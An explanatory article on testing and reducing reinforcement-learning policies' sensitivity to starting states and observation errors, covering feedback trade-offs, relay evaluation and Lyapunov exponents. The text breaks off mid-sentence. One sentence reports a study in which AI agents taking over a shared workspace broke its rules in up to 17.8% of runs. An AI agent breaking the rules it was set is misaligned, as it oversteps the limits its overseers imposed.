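# Sensitivity of learned policies to starting states and observations: how to test for it, explain it and reduce it

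## What a learned policy is and what it means for it to be sensitive

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated walking figure or a program that plays a video game, and the rule is usually a neural network whose settings come from training. A trained policy can score well from its usual starting position and still fail when that position shifts slightly or a sensor reads a little wrong. Its sensitivity is how much its actions, the states that follow or its final score change when the start or an observation changes by a given amount. Any useful policy has some sensitivity, because it has to respond to what happens. The difficulty is distinguishing the responses the task needs from those that make the policy fail.

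### A pole on a cart

One small control task can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a widely used simulated version, the agent receives four numbers at every step: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. It then takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or after 500 steps.

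The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which here is the number of steps the pole stayed up. Researchers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

OpenAI's online tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a description that may leave things out. The four cart-pole numbers give the whole state, but a single camera picture would show only where the pole is, not how fast it is falling. An observation can also be wrong, for example when a sensor has slipped on its mount.

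The initial-state distribution gives the probability of each possible starting state for an episode. In the Farama Foundation's version of CartPole, each of the four numbers in the starting state is drawn uniformly between -0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole starts within about three degrees of upright. A policy that scores 500 from every such start has therefore been tested only on poles that begin almost vertical. It may not be able to recover a pole that begins at 10 degrees, even though the rules permit that angle. A well-trained policy may have little recent experience of such angles because it keeps the pole upright. This is easy to test in simulation, where the user can change the starting range on reset. *Reset-Free Guided Policy Search* (2016) pointed out that returning a physical system to one exact starting state is often impossible or impractical. Some variation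 in the starting state is therefore often unavoidable on hardware.

Each push changes the pole's angle, and the new angle determines the next push. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, call a system connected in a cycle like this a closed loop, and an open loop if something breaks the cycle. They warn that simple cause-and-effect reasoning works badly on closed loops and that one has to analyze the whole system. This matters for sensitivity because inspecting the neural network alone can show how much an action changes when an observation changes, but not whether the cart and pole will then reduce or magnify the difference.

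### Where policies come from

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation.

Five reinforcement learning algorithms recur in research on sensitivity. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and clips its objective to remove the incentive to change the policy very far in a single round of updates. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the return from each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, which suits games with few possible moves. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy for both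 high return and randomness in its actions, so that it keeps exploring. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a policy that always gives the same action for the same input, and uses the lower of two value estimates to avoid overrating actions. Dreamer, whose third version Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learns a model that predicts the outcomes of actions and improves the policy using futures simulated with that model.

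The word "robust" can mislead in this literature. Schulman and colleagues use it to describe a training method that succeeds on many problems without retuning, and Hafner and colleagues use "robustness techniques" to keep learning stable across many kinds of task. An algorithm can be robust in this sense and still produce policies that fail when the starting state changes.

### Starts, growing differences and wrong observations

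"Is this policy sensitive?" runs together three questions with separate answers.

One question is whether the policy works from other starting states. In this case the observations are accurate, so if the pole begins at 8 degrees, the policy receives 8 degrees. A failure means either that the policy responds poorly to that state or that no response would have been good enough.

Another is whether small differences grow over time. Take two runs of the same policy from starts a hair apart and watch the gap. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a SAC policy that controlled a simulated two-legged walker. They changed the angle of the torso by five ten-thousandths of a degree in either direction and left everything else alone. After about 50 steps the runs had come visibly apart, and their total rewards differed significantly. Nothing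 random entered the simulation or the policy; the closed loop did all of the magnifying. (Lyapunov exponents, which express the average rate of such separation as a single number, are the standard measure.)

Growth of this kind does not always lower the reward. On three simpler tasks, two of them versions of cart-pole, Young and Pugeault found that nearby runs under Dreamer drifted apart while the differences in reward shrank. The cart and pole kept moving unpredictably within a region where every position scored well. This doesn't matter to someone playing a game, but it is a problem for an engineer who has to guarantee where a machine will be in ten seconds.

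The remaining question is whether the policy acts well when its observations are wrong. Suppose the pole leans two degrees to the right and a faulty sensor reports two degrees to the left. The policy pushes left, which would be correct for the reported pole but makes the real one fall faster. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes this using two states. The policy picks its action from the observed state, while the environment moves on from the actual one. The goal is then to find the policy with the highest return under the worst observations that the test allows. The limit on those observations is called the perturbation budget.

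The questions are still connected, because a single wrong reading leads to a wrong push, which leaves the pole in a slightly different state. That difference then grows or shrinks like any other, even if the sensor's later readings are correct.

### Ignoring the sensor is no cure

If wrong observations cause harm, a policy that paid them no attention would be safe from them. It would also be worthless, and the mathematics makes the point neatly. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, measure robustness as a loss:

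ρ = J(policy with true observations) - J(same policy with noisy observations),

where J is the expected return. They call a policy "maximally robust" when the loss is zero, and they prove that every constant policy, one with the same action probabilities in every state, qualifies. A cart-pole policy that always pushes left therefore has a perfect score for robustness and drops the pole almost at once. Noise cannot spoil what was never any good.

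Insensitivity and robustness therefore need to be distinguished. A policy is insensitive if its output hardly changes when its input does. Robustness, in the useful sense, means that performance stays acceptable under a stated set of changes, which often requires the output to change quickly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues account for this by keeping only policies whose return is within a chosen tolerance of the best, then looking for the most robust policy among those. Control theory has a similar idea in minimum-attention control, which *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes as meeting performance requirements while limiting how much the control law depends on state and time.

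The stated set of changes also matters. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) changes the mass of the pole, the mass of the cart and the strength of gravity, which tests how the policy copes with altered physics but not with a bad sensor. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) observe in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods for robust reinforcement learning typically deal with small, uncorrelated changes and often overlook structured ones. Even a fixed limit on the size of the changes can mislead, because sensitivity varies from moment to moment. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is more sensitive to the same perturbation when it is about to fall than when it stands firmly.

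Feedback can make a system less sensitive to disturbances but more sensitive to sensor errors, a trade-off control engineers knew about long before neural networks. Boyd's Stanford lecture notes, *Feedback control systems*, use the example of an electric heater that should hold a metal plate at 150°F. With the power fixed in advance and no sensor, a 5°F drop in room temperature leaves the plate 5°F too cold. With a sensor and a controller that raises the power by 10 watts for each degree of shortfall, the error falls to 0.45°F, but sensor errors, which had no effect before, now change the plate's temperature. A disturbance reaches the plate at 1/11 of its size, and a sensor error at 10/11. The two fractions add up to one, and Johansson, in lectures at KTH in Stockholm, states the general rule that sensitivity to disturbances and sensitivity to noise cannot both be zero.

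### The trade-off in one line of algebra

The heated plate has the luxury of settling down by itself. A pole does not, and the simplest model of something that runs away when nobody intervenes is a single number x that a controller tries to hold at zero:

x(t+1) = a x(t) - k (x(t) + e)

Here a is the factor by which x would grow at each step without control. The controller observes x + e, where e is a constant error, and pushes back with strength k, the gain. The gain is this policy's sensitivity in the most literal sense, since it is how much the action changes per unit change in the observation.

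If e is zero, x is multiplied by a - k at each step, and so is the gap between two runs from different starts. When a - k is 1.05 or 0.95, the gap changes by only 5% in one step. After 100 steps, however, it is about 131 times its original size if a - k is 1.05, and about 0.006 times its original size if a - k is 0.95.

When a is 1.2 and the sensor error e is restored, the state comes to rest where the push exactly cancels the natural growth, at -ke/(1 - a + k). With a gain of 0.25, the resting point is -5e, which is five times the sensor's error and opposite in sign. With a gain of 1.2, it is -1.2e. If the gain is below 0.2, the push is too weak to hold the state and x runs away. If it is above 2.2, the controller overshoots by more each time and x swings ever more widely. Åström and Murray list both runaway behavior and unwanted sensor noise among the disadvantages of feedback.

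A camera knocked askew produces a constant error. Sensor noise that changes at every step has a different effect, and the last column of the table shows the typical spread of x when the controller receives an independent random error of typical size σ at each step.

| Gain k | Factor a - k | Offset under a constant error e | Spread under fresh random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.05 | runs away | grows without limit |
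| 0.25 | 0.95 | -5e | 0.80σ |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | -2e | 0.67σ |
| 1.2 | 0 | -1.2e | 1.2σ |
| 2.5 | -1.3 | runs away, side to side | grows without limit |

The gain of 1.2 handles a constant error much better than 0.25 does, but it handles random errors worse because it acts on every false reading at full strength, while the lower gain averages many of them out. No single gain is best for both, so calling a controller robust means little without specifying the kind of error.

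The gain of 0.25 also shows how a policy can pass one test and fail another. Differences between runs die away, but a constant sensor bias makes the state settle five times that bias away from zero. A policy can also pass both of these tests and still be sensitive to where it starts. Suppose the push can never exceed 1 in size, since real motors have limits. With a still at 1.2 and an accurate sensor, a start at 4 returns to zero but a start at 6 never does, because natural growth beyond x = 5 exceeds the strongest push. The controller's behavior near zero would not reveal this threshold.

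A neural network has no single gain k. Its gain varies from state to state and from one input to the next. It can be reasonable along familiar trajectories but erratic a short distance away, so researchers have to find these properties by experiment.

### Test, diagnose, remedy, retest

A high average return from the usual starting states is not enough to answer any of the three questions, so the first step is to test the policy. Each question needs its own experiment: running the policy from new starting states, comparing pairs of runs from almost the same starting state, or altering the observations.

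Diagnosis should come before repair, because different faults can cause the same failure and need different remedies. The policy may rely on a cue that correlates with reward only along the paths it usually takes, which researchers call policy confounding. A cloned policy may make a small mistake, reach a state unlike its training data and make a larger mistake there, which is compounding error. Or the feedback loop may have a poorly chosen gain. In the scalar example, no amount of training from varied starting states would remove the offset of 5e while the gain stayed at 0.25.

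After a remedy is applied, every test has to be rerun, not only the one the policy failed. Raising the gain from 0.25 to 1.2 fixes most of the problem with a biased sensor but makes random noise 50% more harmful. Trained networks can also keep weaknesses that a remedy was meant to remove. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) reported that policies trained to withstand hostile perturbations still reacted strongly to some of the same input changes, called high-sensitivity directions, as policies without that training.

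## Testing a policy from starting states it has not seen

The hard part of testing a policy from new starting states is choosing the states. If a cart-pole policy drops a pole that started at 11 degrees and was already falling fast, the failure means little without knowing whether any policy could have kept it upright.

The tester first chooses starting states from which success is possible, with some evidence that it is. Before looking at any results, the tester fixes the length of the run and the definition of failure. The tester then runs the policy from each start and reports the share of starts that ended in failure, the region where failures were most common, and the mean return. The mean alone can hide severe failures that occur from only a few starts. For example, a cart-pole policy that scores 500 from 95% of starts, but drops the pole almost at once and scores 20 from the rest,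 has a mean return of 476 and so looks only slightly imperfect.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, compare two averages:

generalization gap = mean return from training starts - mean return from unseen starts

Researchers trained policies in simulators where a random seed determines the starting state, using a fixed set of 1 to 100 seeds, and tested them on 100 others. A large gap between training and test performance suggests that the policy has memorized particular starts. But the training and test seeds draw from the same range of states, so a policy can show no gap and still fail everywhere outside that range. To test outside it, researchers have used grids, used multipliers and had one agent take over from another.

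### A grid over the state space

When two numbers describe the state, a tester can cover nearly the whole range of starting states. In *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies*, Jung, Wehenkel and colleagues (2012) did this with a pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum in a single swing, so the policy has to rock it back and forth to build up energy. They trained three kinds of policy from a single start, with the pendulum hanging still, and then ran each one from starts across the whole range of angles and angular velocities.

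The problem is small enough that they could also compute an optimal policy, which let them score each start s by its regret:

regret(s) = return of the optimal policy from s - return of the tested policy from s

From the training start, a neural network scored 89.9 and a look-ahead tree, which simulates various sequences of actions before each move and picks the most promising, scored 93.2. Despite these close scores, their maps of regret looked quite different. The tree policy had almost no regret over large parts of the grid, while the network could lose a lot after a small change in the starting state. The tree's advantage owes little to learning, because it uses a model of the pendulum to plan again from whatever state it is in. It did have regret in a region around the hanging position, which is the usual start, so that start and its neighbors belong in the grid too.

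Grids quickly become too large to test as the number of variables grows. Trying 20 values for each of two variables takes 400 starting states, but doing the same for the eight variables that describe a double pendulum, another of the study's tasks, takes 25.6 billion. For a six-variable model of HIV treatment, Jung and colleagues therefore changed one starting variable at a time, multiplying it by factors from 0.1 to 10. The tree policy's score stayed above 3 billion, compared with 4.2 billion from the usual start. This method cannot reveal failures that occur only when two variables change together. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that they ignored the variables' physical meaning. Raising one cell count tenfold seemed to improve the policy, but it had actually changed the problem.

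### Multiplying the usual start

Zhang and colleagues stretched the whole starting range at once. They replaced each start s₀ with

s₀' = m s₀

and raised m as far as 100. The task was Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, and PPO trained the policies. Returns are negative, so closer to zero is better.

| Training starts | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
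| 1 | -101.1 | -95.5 | -101.1 | -110.3 |
| 5 | -52.8 | -53.6 | -53.9 | -64.5 |
| 10 | -53.7 | -53.7 | -56.7 | -70.7 |
| 100 | -49.7 | -49.2 | -50.3 | -58.9 |

The number of training starts affected the return far more than the multiplier did. Going from one training start to five improved the return by 48 points, whereas multiplying the test starts by 20 lowered the five-start policy's return by about one point. The return clearly fell for every policy only at m = 100. A table of means can't show whether every throw got slightly worse or a few went badly wrong.

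This test is easy to run and works with any number of variables, but m has no fixed physical meaning. An m of 5 hardly changed the results on Thrower, but it would be too large for the cart-pole task. With m = 4, the starting angles run to 11.5 degrees, just inside the 12-degree limit. With m = 5, they run to 14.3 degrees, and about one start in six is over the limit before the policy acts. The multiplier also raises speeds and angles together, so the tester cannot tell which caused a drop in performance.

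### Taking over from another agent

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) uses relay evaluation, in which a different well-trained agent, the "stranger", controls the robot first and hands it over to the agent being tested in the middle of the run. If the stranger earned a high return when it finished the run itself, success was possible from the state at the handover.

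They call a state at step t controllable if it lies on a high-return run of T steps and t is at most T - L, which guarantees that the run lasted at least L more steps. With T at 1,000 and L at 500, the handover always falls in the first half of the run. The test agent fails if the simulator ends the episode within the next 500 steps, which normally means the robot has fallen over.

The experiment used four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid, the hardest to balance. For each robot, Lan and colleagues trained 10 agents with each of four algorithms (SAC, TD3, PPO and a form of PPO that trains against disturbed observations), for a total of 160 agents. Each agent then made 200 runs. The researchers kept the 100 runs with the highest returns and took five states from each, which gave 500 takeover states per agent. They then had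 every agent continue from the other agents' states.

The table gives failure rates when both agents came from the same algorithm and differed only in the random seed of their training.

| Robot | Algorithm | Without a takeover | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid | TD3 | 0.62% | 60.5% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.92% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.00% | 70.1% |
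| Walker2d | TD3 | 0.31% | 36.9% |
| Walker2d | SAC | 0.78% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.85% | 56.5% |
| Hopper | TD3 | 0.53% | 19.8% |
| Hopper | SAC | 0.37% | 32.6% |
| Ant | PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Ant | TD3 | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| Ant | SAC | 0.63% | 2.7% |

A PPO agent controlling the Humanoid robot almost never let it fall when continuing from states the agent had reached itself, but the robot fell four times out of five when the agent took over from another PPO agent. Ant was far easier, presumably because a four-legged robot is hard to knock over. SAC generally did best, and Lan and colleagues suggest that this is because it rewards randomness during training, which exposed the agent to a wider range of states.

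Failure rates vary widely around these averages, though. SAC's 38.0% on Humanoid has a spread of ±33.9 points and depends heavily on the choice of stranger. SAC failed 83.8% of the time when the strangers were PPO agents trained against disturbed observations, but only 16.6% of the time when they were SAC agents with randomly chosen training settings, perhaps because some of those agents ran more slowly and were easier to take over from. A relay failure rate therefore depends on both agents, and it is hard to interpret if the report doesn't say who the strangers were.

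The Humanoid's movements suggested that these failures come from differences in posture. Each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, and no two agents used the same one. After a takeover, the new agent had to move from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling. Most failures came soon after the takeover, which fits this explanation. When SAC took over from other SAC agents, 21.1% of attempts had failed within 50 steps, 30.7% within 100 and 38.0% by the end.

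Lan and colleagues tested whether the simulator was declaring falls too early. They let SAC continue after a fall and counted a failure only if its return over the 500 steps was below 500, whereas a good run earns more than 2,800. The failure rate when SAC took over from SAC strangers dropped from 38.0% to 30.6%, so the rule for declaring a fall accounts for some of the failures but not most.

Training against disturbed observations helped on two of the robots. When they took over from ordinary PPO agents, agents trained this way failed 63.2% of the time on Humanoid and 36.8% on Hopper, compared with 81.6% and 56.5% for ordinary PPO. They failed slightly more often on Walker2d (75.1% compared with 70.1%), and there was no real difference on Ant. The limited benefit is not very surprising, because this training prepares a policy for readings that are slightly off, while taking over in another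 agent's posture is a large change in the true state.

### Do low value estimates give warning?

An agent that could recognize an unfamiliar state might stop or ask for help before it failed. SAC learns to estimate the return expected from each action, so Lan and colleagues compared this estimate between takeover states that SAC agents went on to pass and those they failed. On Humanoid with SAC strangers, the estimate averaged 305 (±182) on passed states and 103 (±136) on failed ones. It averaged 590 (±21) on the agents' own usual states.

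The estimates were lower before failures in every pairing listed, but the ranges overlap heavily. The range within one spread of the average is 123 to 487 for passes and -33 to 239 for failures. If these spreads are standard deviations and the values follow a bell curve, an alarm that goes off below 200 would catch about 76% of the failures but also go off on 28% of the passes. Passes and failures are harder to separate in Hopper, where the averages were 355 (±29) for passes and 337 (±47) for failures. Under the same assumptions, an alarm set halfway between those averages would catch 58% of the failures and go off on 38% of the passes.

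The estimate is better at detecting unfamiliar states than at predicting failure. On the same assumptions, an alarm triggered by estimates below 548 (two standard deviations below the agents' usual values) would go off in about nine in ten of the Humanoid states that the agents then handled without trouble.

Value estimates don't always drop in unfamiliar states, either. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied DQN agents on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. Filling in a single line before play began could cut the score by an order of magnitude, although it left the agent with less to do. The agents consistently overestimated the value of states away from their usual path. A low estimate is therefore a reason to suspect that a policy will do badly,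 but checking only for low estimates can miss failures.

### Hopeless starts and irrelevant ones

An engineer could fairly object that every policy fails from a bad enough start, and that failures from starts that never occur in use don't matter. The methods differ in how well they can rule out these two kinds of failure.

A grid can account for starting states from which no policy can succeed if the tester has an optimal policy to compare with, because no policy can show regret where even the best one earns nothing. Without that benchmark, a map of failures may be mostly a map of impossible states. Multipliers don't prevent this problem, as the cart-pole example shows. Relay evaluation does, because it requires an actual success from each state. Those successes don't prove that a single policy could manage all the states, but there is evidence against needing a specialist for each one. A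 SAC agent that also practiced from its own earlier states, a method called Self-Trajectory Augmentation, failed less than a third as often in most settings.

To check whether their altered starts were playable, Witty and colleagues trained a fresh agent on each kind of change and compared its score with the original agent's score in the normal game. With a random starting position for the player, the fresh agent reached 90% of the normal score, so those starts were playable and the original agent's collapse came from its policy. With some of the enemies removed, the fresh agent reached only 14%, but this does not prove that those starts were unplayable, because the training may have gone badly.

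It is harder to show that the starting states are relevant to how the system will be used. A grid gives equal weight to states the system may visit daily and states it will never see, and a multiplier is no more selective. Relay states at least come from a robot that is working properly. Lan and colleagues have in mind a self-driving system that takes control from a human in the middle of a journey, and the relay test closely resembles that kind of handover. If a robot always starts from its own stance and never takes over from another controller, the 81.6% is better read as a sign that the policy learned one way of walking rather than how to balance in general. It does not predict how often that robot will fall.

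Relay evaluation also leaves out some important states. Strangers contribute states only from their best runs, so these states will seldom include a robot that is stumbling or has been knocked off balance by a shove. Witty and colleagues created some less favorable starting states by letting the agent play normally for a while and then forcing it to take 10 or 20 random actions. They also started agents in states that no sequence of moves from the normal start could produce. *Explore-Go* (2024) also distinguishes reachable from unreachable starting states, and argues that training on more of the reachable ones should improve performance from both kinds.

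### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have applied start-state tests to newer kinds of agent, often with stronger evidence that the task can be completed from the chosen state. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) tested language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands. They let one agent act until the task was exactly two actions from completion, which they confirmed by trying every continuation of one and two actions. They then gave two agents two actions each to finish the task from identical copies of that state. One had been trained only to imitate demonstrations, and the other had been trained further with reinforcement learning.

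From 115 such states, in rooms held out from training, the imitating agent finished 56.5% of the tasks and the reinforcement-learning agent 95.7%. The reinforcement-learning agent finished 96.0% of the tasks from states it had reached itself and 93.8% from states the imitating agent had reached, so it showed no sign of the trouble that SAC and PPO had with states that other agents had reached. However, the imitating agent had reached only 16 of the states, and finishing a task in two moves is much easier than keeping a Humanoid upright for 500 steps.

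Liu and Qian also show why the takeover is needed. The imitating agent reached a state two actions from success in 13.3% of its runs, while the other agent did so in 82.5%. An agent that rarely gets that far may do so mainly on easy tasks, so testing each agent only from states it reached itself would compare them on different tasks.

Testing from the usual starting state can make a policy look worse as well as better. *agent-risk* (2026) covers pairs of AI agents in which the second continues from the workspace the first left. The second agent broke the rules in 17.8% of runs when it started from a clean workspace, 11.5% when it actually took over from the first agent, and about 11.8% when it started from a copy of the workspace saved at the handover.

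*Lost in Recovery* (2026) tests for errors that relay evaluation misses. It starts from a computer-use agent's own run, uses a disturbing policy to steer the agent into an error, and then gives it a limited number of steps to recover. In robotics, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) has an edited policy take over from successful runs of the original, once soon after the gripper first closes and once halfway between that point and completion. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) instead moves a robot's starting pose outside the training range.

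Two studies from 2025 start agents in places they are known to have visited or missed. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* ran a pretrained policy 100 times in each simulated building to find the rooms it could reach, then started the fine-tuned policy from 10 random positions in each of those rooms. *RAD* removed from the training data every path that entered one corner of a maze, then started the policies in that corner. None of these newer tests repeats the Humanoid experiment, so the 2023 figures describe the agents of that time.

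### How many starts are enough

If a policy passes 300 independent starts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. A policy with a true failure rate of p would pass all 300 with probability (1 - p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. When there are no failures, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of starts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 starts. With three failures in 300 starts, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

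All of this assumes independent starts, but five states from one run are not independent, because the robot has much the same gait and posture in all of them. A standard correction divides the number of states by 1 + (k - 1)r, where k is the number of states per run and r is the correlation between their outcomes. For example, 500 states from one stranger, five from each of 100 runs, count as about 167 independent starts if r is 0.5. If the policy never fails, the upper limit on its failure rate is then 1.8% instead of 0.6%. If r is 1, the states count as 100 independent starts and the limit is 3%. Even these limits are too optimistic for strangers in general, since all 100 runs share one agent's habits. Testing 50 states from each of ten strangers would be more informative than testing 500 from one.

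Liu and Qian handle the problem by resampling whole tasks. They ran each task with four random seeds, then estimated their uncertainty from 100,000 random resamples that kept all the runs of a task together.

Finding the worst region takes even more starts. If the tester splits 300 starts evenly among 10 regions, a region with no failures in its 30 starts could still have a true failure rate of 9.5%. A region can also look bad by chance. If the true failure rate were 5% everywhere, at least one region would show a rate of 10% or more about seven times in eight. The tester should therefore run new starts in the worst region and report the failure rate from those.

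## Measuring and slowing the growth of small differences

Testing more starting states gives a better estimate of how often a policy fails, but it doesn't tell an engineer how far ahead the robot's movements can be predicted. For that, the tester compares runs that begin almost identically and measures how fast they separate. The standard measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

λ₁ = (1/t) ln(gap after t steps / starting gap),

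taken in the limit of a tiny starting gap and a very long run. The gap then grows roughly as e^(λ₁t). In the one-number controller described earlier, a gap that grows by 5% per step has an exponent of ln 1.05, or 0.049. One that shrinks by 5% per step has an exponent of ln 0.95, or -0.051.

A robot's state has many variables, so a gap can grow in one direction and shrink in others. As the policy runs, a tiny ball of starting states around the original one stretches into an ellipsoid with one axis for each state variable, and each axis has its own exponent. The maximal exponent is the growth rate of the longest axis, and the sum of the exponents is the growth rate of the volume. With two variables, if one axis doubles at every step while the other shrinks to a quarter, the exponents are 0.69 and -1.39. Their sum is -0.69, so the area halves at every step even though neighboring runs are separating.

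Young and Pugeault classify the closed loop by the signs of these two numbers.

| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable: nearby runs converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: nearby runs separate but stay within a limited region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: nearby runs separate and the volume grows too |

The sign of the Lyapunov exponent is a reliable guide only when the motion stays within bounds. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) point out that a system with an unstable equilibrium can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. One example is a pole standing upright on a cart that nobody pushes. An exponent of zero means that the gap between nearby trajectories neither grows nor shrinks exponentially, although it may still change more slowly.

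### How to measure the exponents

Young and Pugeault used a procedure that Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980. For each starting state, it works like this:

1. Run the policy from the starting state to get a reference run.
2. Start one extra run for each state variable, with that variable changed by 0.0001. The simulated walker has 18 state variables, so it needs 18 extra runs.
3. After 10 steps, measure how far, and in which direction, each extra run is from the reference run.
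4. Make these displacements perpendicular to each other: keep the direction of the first, remove from the second any part that points along the first, and so on. Otherwise they would all turn toward the direction of fastest growth, and only the largest exponent would be measurable.
5. Record the logarithm of the factor by which each displacement has grown or shrunk, then reset its length to 0.0001.
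6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the run has lasted 1,000 steps, then divide each total by 1,000.

They averaged the results over 20 starting states and trained each policy three times with different random seeds. When they varied the settings, the estimates stabilized by 100 rounds of 10 steps and by 20 starting states.

Skipping the resets in step 5 can make the estimated exponent far too low. Suppose the true exponent is 0.16. Without resets, a gap of 0.0001 would grow to about 1 within 60 steps and then nearly stop growing, because a robot's limbs can only be so far out of place. Averaged over 1,000 steps, the exponent would appear to be about 0.009.

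### Which policies were chaotic

The seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. In Pointmass, the policy moves a point to a target. Cartpole Balance starts with the pole near upright, and Cartpole Swingup starts with it hanging down. In three other tasks, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and Cheetah Run uses a different two-legged figure. Young and Pugeault trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on each task and also measured the exponent when the agent took no action.

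| Tasks | SAC and TD3 | Dreamer V3 | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass, Cartpole Balance, Cartpole Swingup | Stable | Mildly chaotic | Exponent of 0 |
| Walker Stand, Walker Walk, Walker Run, Cheetah Run | Chaotic | Chaotic | Exponent of 0 |

The simpler tasks reward the agent for holding the system in one place. A policy that does this by returning the system to that place also removes small differences between runs, which fits the negative exponents for SAC and TD3. Under Dreamer, the system kept circling instead of settling.

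The exponent was zero when the robot took no action, so the growth came from the policy and the robot acting together. This doesn't show that a better policy could have avoided the chaos. A walker that takes no action collapses, and a robot lying on the floor is easy to predict, so walking could still be chaotic under any policy.

Young and Pugeault don't state whether their exponents are per step or per second, but they are fairly clearly per step. The evidence is the walker whose runs diverged about 50 steps after its torso angle was changed by 0.0005 degrees. Dreamer's exponent on the same task, Walker Walk, was 0.16. At 0.16 per step, a gap would grow about 3,000 times in 50 steps, from 0.0005 degrees to about 1.5 degrees. At 0.16 per second, it would grow by only 22%, because 50 steps last 1.25 seconds in this simulator. The comparison is rough because SAC controlled that walker, but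 only the per-step reading comes close to explaining the divergence.

Learned policies can be stable on other kinds of task too. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) measured the exponents of a recurrent network trained to navigate mazes and found that they peaked at about -0.004. At that rate, a gap halves roughly every 170 steps.

### When diverging runs cost reward

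Two walkers can be out of step with each other and both walk well, because the reward for walking depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, not on which foot is in front. Dreamer's return on Walker Walk averaged 948.6 out of a possible 1,000, even though it had one of the highest exponents in the study.

Young and Pugeault therefore computed a separate exponent for the reward. They treated the sequence of rewards as a one-dimensional trajectory and measured how fast the rewards of two nearby runs separated. The exponent was negative on the three simpler tasks, even under Dreamer, and positive for all three algorithms on the walker and cheetah tasks.

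A positive reward exponent doesn't show how much the return can change. If the reward dips slightly at each footfall, two walkers out of step will receive different rewards at almost every moment but similar totals, so the tester also has to compare whole returns. Young and Pugeault did this for a SAC walker, changing its starting state by varying amounts in one fixed direction. The policy did well on average, but some of these tiny changes greatly reduced its total reward.

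Divergence can be useful. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, measure growth over a fixed number of steps from each starting state, which gives a map instead of a single number. They look for ridges of high divergence around obstacles on this map. If one run passes an obstacle on the left and its neighbor passes on the right, the two separate quickly, as a designer would want. Their safety score is the average exponent along the edges of unsafe regions, and a higher score is better.

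Convergence can be a bad sign, since runs also converge on places where the agent gets stuck. Nasir and Zenati look for places outside the goal where many runs end, then restart the policy there and count how often it reaches the goal.

Their map also gives a limit on separation. If the exponent is at most σ throughout a convex region, then after T steps

final gap ≤ e^(σT) × starting gap.

With σ = 0.05 and T = 50, for example, a starting gap below 0.008 guarantees a final gap below 0.1. The guarantee is weaker in practice because Nasir and Zenati estimate the exponents from points on a grid, which can miss a sharp peak between them. The proof also requires the final state to vary smoothly with the starting state, but their DQN agents switch abruptly from one action to another.

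### Sensitivity to the policy's parameters

So far the policy has stayed fixed while its starting state changed. Training instead makes small changes to the policy network's parameters and relies on the return changing gradually in response. Wang and colleagues proved that the maximal Lyapunov exponent limits how gradual this change is guaranteed to be.

A small difference grows by a factor of e^λ per step, while discounting multiplies the weight of later rewards by γ per step. If λ is less than -ln γ, discounting outpaces the growth, and the effect of a small difference on the return stays in proportion to its size. Above that threshold, which is about 0.01 at the common discount factor of 0.99, the difference grows faster than discounting can offset.

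Suppose that a difference of size δ grows until it reaches about 1. This takes ln(1/δ)/λ steps, and by then discounting has reduced the weight of each reward to

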